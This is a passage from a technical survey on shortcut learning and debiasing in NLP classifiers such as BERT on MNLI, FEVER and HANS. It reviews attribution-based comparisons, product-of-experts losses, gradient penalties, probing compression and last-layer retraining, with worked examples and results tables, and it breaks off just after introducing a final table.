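This matters more when comparing two different models, because an attribution method may describe one better than the other. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) compared BERT and RoBERTa using a test that deletes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the model's output falls. It rescaled the results to make the models comparable, and the best attribution method then scored 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa on a set of long Yelp reviews. The paper suggests that RoBERTa fits the simplifying assumptions of attribution methods less well, such as that features act independently, but it does not test this. Nobody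 has checked whether omission scores are equally reliable for BERT and TinyBERT.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar also did not report the similarity between two ordinary BERTs trained from different random seeds, so there is no baseline for how similar two models should be. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) argues that such models should have stable explanations if they are functionally equivalent, but illustrates that their attributions can differ in practice. If two ordinary BERTs also handled 20 percent of shared correct examples differently by the same threshold, much of the 32 percent on MNLI would be variation between runs, whereas nearly all of it would need another explanation if they differed on only 2 percent.

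### The premise words left out

In the two partial-input comparisons, the vectors cover only the tokens of the hypothesis or claim. The ordinary BERT also has omission scores for the premise, but the cosine excludes them. This is reasonable for comparing how the models treat the words that both receive, but it misses any difference in their use of the premise, which is needed to do the task but not to exploit the cue.

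Model B shows how much this can matter. Its similarity to the hypothesis-only model is 0.998 on the four hypothesis tokens. Suppose that deleting "left" from the premise would also lower its logit for contradiction by 1.4, and that the other premise words have no effect. The hypothesis-only model's scores for all premise words are exactly zero, since its output cannot depend on them. In general, adding the premise to both vectors gives

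cos over both sentences = cos over the hypothesis × (length of the main model's hypothesis scores / length of all its scores).

For model B, this is 0.998 × 1.42 / 1.99 = 0.71. Model B looks almost identical to the biased model by the first measure but clearly different by the second.

The figures of 32.0 and 30.0 percent may therefore understate how often the evidence differs overall. The TinyBERT comparisons avoid this problem because their vectors cover both sentences. Their MNLI result was nearly the same, at 32.4 percent, but the biased model, the set of shared correct examples and the threshold also changed, so this does not show that including the premise made no difference.

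In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) used integrated gradients to estimate where an ordinary BERT's strongest evidence lies. This attribution method adds up a model's gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. For each example, they noted whether the highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis or claim.

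| True label | MNLI: top word in the hypothesis | FEVER: top word in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment / supports | 75.8% | 99.4% |
| Contradiction / refutes | 94.6% | 99.9% |
| Neutral / not enough information | 96.3% | 83.8% |

Leaving out the premise or passage may lose more than the table suggests, because the table covers only the top word. A model could spread a lot of weight over several premise words without any of them ranking first. Du and colleagues also took the attributions from the representations that BERT passes to its classifier, not from the original words. Each word's representation by then contains information from both sentences, so a high score for a hypothesis word may reflect a comparison with the premise.

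Their results also help show how often the main evidence is a likely cue, which omission similarity does not measure. They ranked words by how strongly they are associated with each label in the training data and took the top 5 percent. The word with the highest importance score for an ordinary BERT was in this group for 25.3 percent of MNLI training examples and 10.8 percent of FEVER examples. These figures cover all training examples, not only those both models get right, and the group includes function words and punctuation. Still, the figures suggest that an ordinary BERT's strongest single piece of evidence is usually not one of the words most closely tied to a label.

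### Does down-weighting waste data?

Amirkhani and Pilehvar infer that down-weighting every example the biased model gets right wastes training data. Their measurements only partly support this because they compared fully trained models on validation examples, whereas a debiasing method reweights training examples while the main model is still learning. A model could rely on the cue early in training and on other evidence by the end.

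Du and colleagues found signs of such a change. They split the MNLI training set into a half with strong shortcuts and a harder half, then trained BERT on one half after the other. When the shortcut half came first, validation accuracy rose quickly, then fell when training moved to the harder half. They take this to mean that models pick up shortcuts in the first few training steps and attend to the harder examples later.

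One of the two measures they used to identify shortcut examples compares the model's evidence after its first pass through the data with its evidence at the end of training. Where the two versions gave the same label, they computed the cosine similarity of the attributions and treated a high similarity as a sign of a shortcut. They did not report how often the evidence changed on these examples.

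Amirkhani and Pilehvar also did not retrain a model with full weight restored to the examples the two models handled differently, so they could not say how much those examples would help. Modarressi and colleagues later built a training method on the idea.

### A debiased model in place of the ordinary one

The main model in all four comparisons was an ordinary BERT, so the one-third to one-half estimate applies to standard training, not to the effect of debiasing.

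Even if a debiased BERT differed from the biased model on a larger share of examples, that alone would not show that debiasing had worked. Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge that a main model may treat an example differently from the biased model but still exploit a different bias.

No published study appears to have repeated the omission comparison with a debiased model. Modarressi and colleagues computed attributions for a main model while debiasing it, but published only accuracies. In 2026, Mathew compared a debiased model with a hypothesis-only model, but compared only their labels. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear whether debiased models depend less on superficial features. Several studies are similar to the original comparison, but each differs from it in an important way.

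*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023) compared how much each sentence of a text contributed to the answers of a biased and an unbiased question-answering model. In the unbiased model, the first sentence contributed heavily only when it contained the answer, whereas in the biased model it contributed about 50 percent wherever the answer was. One test covered correct predictions with the answer in the first sentence, where both models could be expected to rely heavily on that sentence. Its contribution in the biased model still clustered around 50 percent. This is evidence that two models can reach correct answers with different patterns of attribution, but the paper does not test a debiasing method.

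*Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared a debiased BERT with an ordinary one on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, in which most pairs share nearly all their words. BERT uses attention to draw information from each token into the representation it uses to classify the pair. On average, the ordinary BERT gave words found in only one of the sentences 0.25 percent less attention than words found in both, while the debiased BERT gave them 0.27 percent more.

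The same shift appeared among true paraphrases, where the overlap cue points to the right answer. That makes it relevant to examples both models get right, but Wang and colleagues did not separate correct answers from wrong ones. They also designed their training method to change attention directly. The shift is small, and they note that researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's answer.

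Li and colleagues showed word attributions before and after debiasing for one MNLI example, with the premise "Sweeney, we are flying low" and the hypothesis "We are flying low to the ground." Before debiasing, the model focused on "Sweeney"; afterwards, the scores were spread more evenly over the words. Only the debiased model got this example right, so it doesn't show whether the two models use the same evidence when both are correct. The more even scores are also close to what the model was trained to produce, because the training method masks words with high attributions and penalises the model when its prediction changes.

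Du and colleagues published an example that the ordinary and debiased models both labelled correctly with high confidence. The premise describes a building site and states that "the lot upon which it is being built had been vacant", and the hypothesis is "the lot had been vacant". The ordinary BERT predicted entailment with probability 1.00, and its attributions fell only on words in the hypothesis. Their debiasing method trains a new model to imitate the ordinary one, but first flattens the ordinary model's probabilities on examples with strong shortcuts. The debiased BERT predicted entailment with probability 0.99, and its attributions fell on both sentences.

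Du and colleagues see this as a shift towards the evidence the task requires. They add that the debiased model still relied heavily on shortcuts for some examples, but do not say how many. Even the published example is ambiguous, because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. A model that had moved from a cue in the hypothesis to the word-overlap shortcut could produce the same attributions.

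## Training that compares evidence as well as answers

Product of experts shrinks the training step on any example that the biased model answers correctly and confidently, regardless of what evidence the main model uses. Modarressi and colleagues designed a loss that shrinks the step mainly when the two models also rely on the same tokens.

### From token scores to a loss

Omission scores are slow to compute during training, because each deleted token needs its own run of the model. Modarressi and colleagues used a faster attribution method, gradient times input. BERT represents each token as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The method finds the gradient of the predicted label's logit with respect to each number, multiplies the number by its gradient, and takes the length of the resulting vector as the token's score:

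s(t) = ‖ h_t ⊙ ∂f(x)_y / ∂h_t ‖,

where h_t is the embedding of token t, f(x)_y is the logit and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. For a made-up embedding of only two numbers, 2 and −1, with gradients of 0.5 and 0.3, the products are 1.0 and −0.3 and the score is √(1.0² + 0.3²) = 1.04.

The cosine similarity of the two models' scores, ρ, then sets the balance between two losses:

loss = w · (−ln c(y)) + α · (1 − w) · (−ln m(y)), with w = ρ^(c(y)^β).

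m(y) is the main model's probability for the true label, and c(y) is the combined probability from product of experts. When ρ is 1, w is also 1 and the loss is ordinary product of experts. As ρ falls, the loss moves towards standard cross-entropy, which doesn't use the biased model. The hyperparameter α scales the cross-entropy part, and β controls how much the combined prediction affects w.

In the pair about Jobs, the biased model gave the true label a probability of 0.9 and the main model gave it 0.6, so c(y) was 0.964. With α and β both at 1, a similarity of 0.2 gives w = 0.2^0.964 = 0.21 and a loss of 0.21 × 0.04 + 0.79 × 0.51 = 0.41. A similarity of 0.9 gives w = 0.90 and a loss of 0.08. If w is treated as a constant, the gradient on the true label's score is 0.32 at a similarity of 0.2 and 0.07 at a similarity of 0.9. In standard training it is 0.40.

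The next table keeps the main model at 0.6 and varies the biased model.

| Biased model's prediction | Product of experts | Similarity 0.9 | Similarity 0.2 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Each label 1/3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| True label 0.05, a wrong label 0.9 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.70 | 0.51 |

Similarity matters most when the biased model is confidently right. When it is confidently wrong, the exponent c(y)^β is small, so w stays near 1 and the example keeps most of the extra weight that product of experts gives it.

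The scores are never negative, which is a weakness because a token can count for the answer in one model and against it in the other, yet get the same score in both. Unrelated scores can also look similar. Two independent sets of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75 on a long input, which would give the pair about Jobs a loss of only 0.15. Real scores may be concentrated on fewer tokens, which would lower the cosine, but the loss does not correct for the similarity between unrelated scores.

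### Accuracy over six runs

For MNLI, the biased model was TinyBERT, and ρ covered both sentences. For FEVER, the biased model was a claim-only BERT, and ρ covered only the claim. Modarressi and colleagues computed the biased model's scores once, before training, and recomputed the main model's scores during training. After trying 24 combinations of α and β, they used α = 1 and β = 1 for MNLI, and α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 for FEVER.

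The table gives mean accuracy in percent with the standard deviation over six random seeds. The version without similarity combines the two losses with fixed weights.

| Training | MNLI, matched | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 81.1 ± 0.4 | 68.0 ± 1.5 | 80.1 ± 0.9 | 62.7 ± 3.0 |
| Both losses, without similarity | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 66.6 ± 0.7 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 65.2 ± 2.3 |
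| Both losses, with similarity | 82.8 ± 0.3 | 68.1 ± 0.7 | 85.5 ± 1.1 | 67.0 ± 2.0 |

The similarity method scores 1.7 points higher than plain product of experts on MNLI, a gain far larger than the variation between runs. Their average HANS scores are almost the same, but with six runs and this much spread, the true difference could be about 1.6 points either way.

Comparing the last two rows is the better test of similarity itself. Adding similarity raises the HANS score by 1.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.3, and lowers the MNLI score by 0.5 points. This looks slightly better than a simple trade-off. On a straight line between the first two rows, a method with 82.8 percent on MNLI would score about 66.9 percent on HANS, more than a point below the actual result. However, nobody has tested whether fixed weights between the settings in those two rows would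 fall on the line.

On FEVER-Symmetric, the gain is 1.8 points, with an interval from about −1 to 4.5, so the data are compatible with either a useful improvement or none.

Even a reliable gain on HANS would not prove that the similarity scores helped by identifying different evidence. The scores also make the weights vary between examples and during training, which might help by itself. A control could shuffle the scores among examples, which would keep the same spread of weights but break their link to each example's evidence. Modarressi and colleagues do not report such a control.

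The paper also doesn't report how similar the two models' evidence was after training, so its results don't show that evidence on shared correct examples changed. The loss doesn't reward the main model for moving away from the cue. Raising the similarity on the pair about Jobs from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.08. The paper doesn't specify whether training passes gradients through the similarity score. If it does, the main model can reduce its loss by copying the biased model's pattern of evidence. If training instead holds the score fixed at each step, this incentive disappears, and the score only affects how much the example counts.

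### Penalties on aligned gradients

Other methods directly train models to use different evidence. Suppose every training example has two features, both equal to +1 for one label and −1 for the other. A model can classify every example correctly using either feature alone. A model that uses only the first feature has gradient (1, 0), and one that uses only the second has gradient (0, 1). The two models give identical answers on the training data, but their gradients are at right angles.

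Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, trained several networks together with a penalty on gradients that point the same way. They call two models locally independent at an input if the small change that most increases one model's output leaves the other's unchanged. For a small step of size ε in the direction of model g's gradient, the change in model f is

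f(x + ε∇g) − f(x) ≈ ε ∇f · ∇g,

which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. The training loss adds up the networks' ordinary prediction losses and, for each pair, λ times the average of cos²(∇f, ∇g). Squaring the cosine penalises opposite gradients as well as matching ones.

The experiments used small networks on tables of numbers. With no penalty, networks trained from different random starts had an average cos² of 0.8 to 1 on all five benchmark datasets. The BERT comparisons lack a baseline of this kind, although this one may not carry over to language models. With the penalty, cos² fell to 0 on most of the datasets. Ross and colleagues also trained on the half of each dataset closest to the average and tested on the other half. The AUC of the combined networks rose from 0.87 to 0.96 on one dataset and from 0.92 to 0.96 on another, and changed by at most 0.01 on the other three.

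In ordinary networks trained on a hospital dataset, high creatinine slightly raised a patient's predicted chance of survival. This puzzled the intensive-care doctors who reviewed the models, since high creatinine indicates kidney failure. Two networks trained with the penalty divided the main features between them, and in one of them high creatinine raised the predicted risk of death. The ordinary networks had apparently relied on other measures of kidney function that carry much the same information.

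How much the evidence can differ depends on the data. The penalty raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training examples, but it brought no gain with the full cohort of about a million hospital visits, where tuning selected the weakest penalty available.

Gradients at right angles can also be misleading. Ross and colleagues point out that two models may differ only in directions in which real inputs never vary, and so behave identically on all realistic data. They therefore compare gradients only along directions in which the data do vary. But in the example with two features, the training data vary only along the diagonal where the features are equal, and the two models are indistinguishable along it. If one feature is a cue and the other is the real reason for the label, this comparison misses the difference between the models that matters when the cue fails.

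Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, used a similar penalty on image classifiers and then checked separately which evidence each model used. Each training image was a collage of four blocks containing a handwritten digit (from the MNIST dataset), a house number (SVHN), an item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and an object (CIFAR-10). Any one block was enough to predict the label. For each test set, they randomised three of the blocks, so a model could do better than chance only by using the fourth. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best model on each test set.

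| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models, different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 32 models with the gradient penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Models trained with only that block predictive | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All the ordinary models used the digit and ignored the other three blocks. With the penalty, different models specialised in different blocks, and each typically did well on only one test set. The test sets measure reliance by changing the image, without using gradients, so they confirm that the penalty changed which evidence the models used. When Teney and colleagues penalised only the size of the gradients, accuracy on the other three blocks stayed at chance, so the effect came from making the gradients differ between models.

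The penalty makes the models differ but doesn't show which one is right. If each activity in a photo dataset always appears in the same kind of place, the labels could describe either the activity or the place. Teney and colleagues therefore choose a model in a later step, using outside information such as a small out-of-distribution test. They get their best results by assuming that this step always picks the best model.

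### Comparing outputs with and without cue words

The masking penalty of Li and colleagues, called divergence-based regularization, works within a single model. To choose the words to mask, it uses integrated gradients on an ordinary BERT and takes the three tokens with the highest scores in each example. The loss is

loss = −ln m(y) + λ · JSD(p, p′),

where p and p′ are the model's label probabilities with and without the words. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical.

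Suppose the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 for the pair about Jobs and 0.4 when "never" is masked, with the rest split evenly between the other labels. The divergence is 0.15. With λ at 1.5, the value used for MNLI, the penalty is 0.22, about twice the standard loss of 0.11.

A model that compares the two sentences correctly would also be penalized, since its answer should depend on "never" too. To limit this problem, Li and colleagues train a small classifier on the three selected words alone and mask words more often when its prediction is confident, a sign that the example may be solvable by a shortcut. But the classifier would also be confident on a contradiction containing "never", so this adjustment may not prevent the penalty there.

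The classifier's accuracy is also suspiciously high. It was right on 97.25 percent of MNLI examples outside its training sample, whereas Gururangan and colleagues' classifier reached only 54 percent on MNLI using whole hypotheses. One possible reason is that the choice of words reveals the label, since the method selects the three words by their contribution to the true label, using a network already trained on the same examples. If so, confidence would be a poor guide to whether an example contains a shortcut.

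The method raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4 to 68.6 percent and on FEVER-Symmetric from 55.1 to 59.2, and left MNLI accuracy unchanged at 84.5. Masking the words in every example raised HANS only to 67.4 and left FEVER-Symmetric at 55.1. Li and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between seeds, but Modarressi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.7 points on HANS for an ordinary BERT.

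The penalty compares real outputs, so a low value on new examples would be direct evidence that the model's answers no longer depend on the masked words. Li and colleagues do not report the divergence after training.

### When an attribution becomes a training target

Training can also change the attributions directly, for example by penalising high scores for cue words. But the model may learn to produce attributions that look better while still using the same evidence.

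Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested for this in a classifier of film reviews. During training, they penalised the classifier when its attributions differed from the words people had marked as the reasons for the label. They then checked it with attribution methods not used in training.

The table shows averages over 15 seeds. The columns for attribution methods give the AUC, in percent, for ranking the marked words above the others. Top-layer attention uses only the network's last layer, while the other methods use many layers. In the rows with a strict limit, training had to keep the penalty close to its lowest achievable value. The last column gives the F1 score for classifying reviews from a different dataset.

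| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient times input | DecompX | F1 on new reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 |
| Strict limit on attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 90.6 |
| Strict limit on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 89.6 |
| Strict limit on gradient times input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 75.8 |

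Training on attention more than doubled the attention score but hardly changed the scores from the other methods in the table. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that training changed the network's last layer, while its lower layers continued to use unmarked words. The model was also more accurate on out-of-distribution reviews, so neither improvement meant that it relied more on the marked words.

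Attention rollout combines attention across all layers, which makes this kind of evasion harder. A strict limit on rollout improved every attribution score, but the model classified reviews less accurately. The limit on gradient times input, the method that Modarressi and colleagues used, raised that method's score by 31 points but the DecompX score by only 3. It also made accuracy on new reviews very unstable, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

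Recent work addresses this problem during training. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that commonly used attributions are a poor signal to optimise, and they train models to have stable attributions and rely less on shortcuts. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) makes the related point that an attribution is a valid training signal only if it reflects what affects the prediction.

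A more direct check is to remove either the shortcut or the real evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning* (2026) does this with images whose foreground and shortcut are controlled separately. Training on explanations reduced reliance on the shortcut most easily when the shortcut could be isolated from the foreground. An objective based on uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on images with only the shortcut, but often lowered accuracy on images with only the foreground too. A model that uses the shortcut less may therefore also have become worse at using the real evidence.

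### Attributions after debiasing for hate speech

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared 16 variants of attribution methods on models that detect hate speech. The cues were words that identify a social group, such as a race or religion. They debiased models by penalizing the attribution scores of these words.

They also measured bias without using attributions. For each comment, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and recorded how much the model's probability changed. They calculated the correlation between this change and the attribution score of the group words. A high correlation means the attribution method is good at finding the comments on which the model is biased.

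The table shows the correlations for racial bias in an ordinary BERT and how they changed in versions debiased with attributions. "Length" means that a method reduces each token's vector of numbers to its length, as Modarressi and colleagues do.

| Attribution method | Correlation in ordinary BERT | After debiasing with attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (masking one token at a time) | 0.62 | Little change, or better |
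| Gradient, length | 0.50 | Little change, or better |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.49 | Little change, or better |
| DeepLift, length | 0.50 | Little change, or better |
| Attention | 0.62 | Much weaker, especially after training on attention |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | Weaker after training on gradient-based scores |

Occlusion and gradient times input could still find biased predictions after debiasing. This is encouraging for the two methods used in the BERT experiments on MNLI and FEVER, since the omission score is close to occlusion and *Guide the Learner* uses gradient times input. Attention, which worked as well as occlusion in the ordinary model, became much less reliable after debiasing.

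However, a model that treats "black" and "white" as equally strong signs of hate speech will give the same answer when one replaces the other. The test would count it as unbiased on that comment even though its answer depends on a group word. The correlation also covers only comments within one model and, like cosine similarity, ignores the overall size of the scores.

Wang and colleagues tried to use average attribution scores to rank ordinary and debiased models by fairness, but no attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the group words in a validation set and measuring the change in output. They suggest that debiasing can change the attributions themselves, which would make scores harder to compare between an ordinary and a debiased model than between two predictions of the same model.

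## What debiased networks still represent and what they use

The comparisons so far mostly score the words of the input. Researchers have also examined representations, the lists of numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. A representation can contain information that the answer doesn't depend on. For example, BERT's representation of the pair about Jobs could record the word "never" while the classification layer gives that record no weight. Finding a cue inside a debiased network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

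### The same features with different weights

Suppose an ordinary model and a debiased model reduce every input to the same two features: a core feature, which reflects what the task is about, and a cue. Each feature is +1 when it points to the positive label and −1 when it points to the negative label. Each model's last layer computes a weighted sum of the two features, and the model chooses the positive label if the sum is above zero. The ordinary model has a weight of 1 on the core feature and 3 on the cue. The debiased model has a weight of 3 on the core feature and 0.3 on the cue.

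The table gives the sums for three inputs whose true label is positive.

| Core feature and cue | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), cue points to the right label | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 |
| (1, −1), cue points to the wrong label | 1 − 3 = −2 | 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 |
| (1, 0), cue removed | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

Both models classify (1, 1) correctly, but the cue supplies 75 percent of the ordinary model's score and 9 percent of the debiased model's. The cosine similarity of the contributions, (1, 3) and (3, 0.3), is

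(1 · 3 + 3 · 0.3) / (√10 · √9.09) = 3.9 / 9.53 = 0.41.

The models have the same features and give the same answer, but they use different evidence.

A classifier trained to read the cue from the two features would work equally well on either model. The debiased network could even store the cue as 3 or −3 and give it a weight of 0.1. The cue would still contribute only 0.3 to the score, but it would be easier to detect above any noise in the representation.

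Removing the cue on (1, 1) lowers the ordinary model's score by 3 and the debiased model's by 0.3, but changes neither model's answer. So when we remove a feature in an experiment, we need to record the change in the score as well as the answer.

### How easily a probe finds the cue

Mendelson and Belinkov measured how easily a cue can be read from ordinary and debiased BERTs. They trained linear probes, small classifiers that test what information a representation contains, on the representation that BERT passes to its classification layer. One probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, another whether the hypothesis repeats a stretch of the premise, and a third whether the hypothesis or claim contains one of 27 negative words. Half of the examples for each probe had the property.

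A probe's accuracy doesn't show how hard the information was to find. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression, which depends on how quickly the probe learns. Imagine sending the probe's labels to someone who already has the representations. With two equally common labels, each costs one bit. The sender transmits the first 2 percent of the labels this way, and both sides train the same probe on them. Each label in the next block then costs −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The two sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue in growing blocks until they reach the end. Compression is

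C = bits needed without a probe / bits needed with the probe.

If the cue is easy to extract from a representation, the probe learns to predict it correctly and with high confidence from few examples, so the compression C is high. For word overlap on MNLI, encoding the 18,542 training labels takes 18,542 bits without a probe, about 5,800 bits at a compression of 3.2, and about 3,900 bits at 4.8.

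The table shows results for word overlap on MNLI, averaged over five seeds. The last column gives accuracy on HANS examples where all the words overlap but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Confidence regularization resembles Du and colleagues' debiasing method, but it uses a biased model to choose which of the ordinary model's predictions to flatten.

| BERT | Compression | Probe accuracy, percent | HANS non-entailment, percent |
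|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Ordinary, trained on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss with TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

Training on MNLI made overlap easier to read from BERT's representations, and debiasing made it easier still. All eight debiased versions had higher compression than the ordinary BERT. The version debiased with focal loss and TinyBERT was almost twice as accurate as the ordinary model on examples where the overlap shortcut fails, yet overlap was also easier to read from its representations.

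Mendelson and Belinkov also asked whether the methods that help most on out-of-distribution tests make the cue easiest to extract from the model's representations. They correlated each debiased model's compression with its improvement over the ordinary model on those tests. The number of models is in brackets.

| Cue | SNLI | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words | 0.76 (6) | −0.26 (7) | 0.29 (7) |
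| Word overlap | 0.75 (7) | 0.36 (8) | – |
| Repeated stretch of the premise | 0.67 (7) | 0.63 (8) | – |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but none is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, which would require a correlation of at least 0.81 with six models, 0.754 with seven and 0.71 with eight. The correlations are also not independent, since many come from the same models. High compression does not always come with a large gain, as confidence regularization had one of the highest compressions for overlap on MNLI but the smallest gain on HANS.

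Comparing different settings of the same method gives better evidence. Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4 in debiased focal loss, where a higher γ gives easy examples less weight. On MNLI, compression rose with γ for both overlap and repeated stretches.

The main finding has exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularization lowered compression for overlap from the ordinary BERT's 4.6 to 4.2, and focal loss with TinyBERT lowered it to 4.1, yet both methods improved accuracy on HANS. For negative words on MNLI, every debiased model had higher compression than the ordinary one, but several did no better on hard test examples. On FEVER, compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31, and several of these increases were no larger than the variation between seeds.

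To check whether debiasing simply makes all information easier to read, Mendelson and Belinkov tested nine linguistic properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is plural. Average compression was slightly higher in the debiased models for all nine, but most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Compression for tense rose from 2.38 to 2.52, far less than it did for overlap.

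### Why debiasing might strengthen a cue's representation

The loss functions suggest one explanation, which Mendelson and Belinkov do not test. Take an example whose label remains uncertain even to an ideal reader, with probabilities p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for contradiction, entailment and neutral. A biased model sees "never" and predicts b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Product of experts has its lowest expected loss when the combined prediction equals p, which requires the main model's probabilities to satisfy

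m(k) ∝ p(k) / b(k).

The three ratios are 0.67, 4 and 4, so the main model should give contradiction a probability of only 0.08, compared with 0.6 if the biased model had no preference. The main model's best output therefore depends on the cue, but in reverse, because "never" makes contradiction less likely.

For example reweighting and debiased focal loss, the best output satisfies

m(k) ∝ p(k) · (1 − b(k))^γ.

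The probability of contradiction should then be 0.14 when γ is 1 and 0.02 when γ is 2. A higher γ requires a stronger correction against the cue, and a network can make that correction only if it detects the cue. This would fit the finding that compression rises with γ. The effect disappears when the label is certain, because the best output is then the same with or without debiasing.

If this happens in practice, a debiased model could label the pair about Jobs correctly by comparing the sentences while treating "never" as weak evidence for another label. A probe would detect "never" in this model just as well as in one that used the word to predict contradiction.

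Mendelson and Belinkov also note that a cue that is easier to decode from a model's representations is not necessarily harmful. A model has to recognise negation to do NLI properly, and their negative-word probe doesn't test whether the model represents what the negation applies to.

### Retraining only the last layer

Experiments with images have tested more directly whether debiasing changes a model's features or only the weights it gives them. Waterbirds, a common dataset, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the cue. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 have a background that doesn't match the bird.

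Bird type and background divide the images into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, usually one with mismatched backgrounds. Standard training minimises the average loss over all images, and the smallest group, with 56 images, makes up only 1.2 percent of them. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the group that currently has the highest:

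minimise over the network's weights: max over groups g of L_g,

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, it gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses as training proceeds. It needs to know the background of every training image, whereas the methods built around TinyBERT need no labels for the cue.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared the features learned by the two kinds of training. They replaced each trained network's last layer and trained only the new one, using held-out images with equal numbers from each of the four groups. The new layer can only reweight features the network already computes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, had introduced this procedure as a debiasing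 method.

| Training of the full network | Worst-group accuracy with its own last layer | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO was 21.8 points better than standard training with the original last layers, but retraining the last layers eliminated this advantage. The standard network had evidently learned enough about the birds to classify them well, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

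The result was similar on five other datasets, including MNLI with negation as the cue. After retraining, no method designed to protect the worst group beat standard training by more than one or two points. The best networks trained with group DRO gained almost nothing from a new last layer, which suggests their original weights were already close to the best available.

Kirichenko and colleagues found further evidence that a network can learn the core feature and still be misled by the cue. A standard network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent on ordinary Waterbirds images and 93.7 percent when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. They also found that the logits for a complete image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. A waterbird on water therefore resembles the input (1, 1) in the two-feature example. The bird and the water both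 favour the right label, and debiasing can change how much each contributes without changing the answer.

Pretraining limits what Waterbirds can show about debiasing. All these networks had already learned to recognise objects, including birds, from ImageNet, a large image collection. When Izmailov and colleagues trained only a new last layer of such a network on Waterbirds, it reached 88.2 percent worst-group accuracy. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the new last layer raised this to 92.9 percent. Standard training and group DRO may have ended with similar features because both started with most of the features they needed. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning.

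They also trained last layers to predict the cue instead of the label. In a network with standard training on Waterbirds, a new last layer could identify the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91 percent. Training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to read than it was after pretraining. In photographs of celebrities, where the label is hair colour and the cue is gender, gender became harder to read in many networks. So the increase that Mendelson and Belinkov found when they trained BERT is not a general rule.

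Equal worst-group accuracy shows only that a linear layer can extract the answer from two networks' features about equally well. The networks' features may still differ. The best way to compare evidence would be to compare a network with a copy that has had only its last layer retrained, because the two share all their features. Each feature's contribution to the score is its value times its weight, so the contributions on an example both get right could be compared exactly, as in the two-feature example, without an attribution method.

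### Neurons that respond to both the cue and the object

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, argue that a retrained model can still be susceptible to the cue. They repeated the Waterbirds experiment and added a medical dataset of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did, so Le and colleagues pasted patches into images of malignant lesions to test that combination.

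The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

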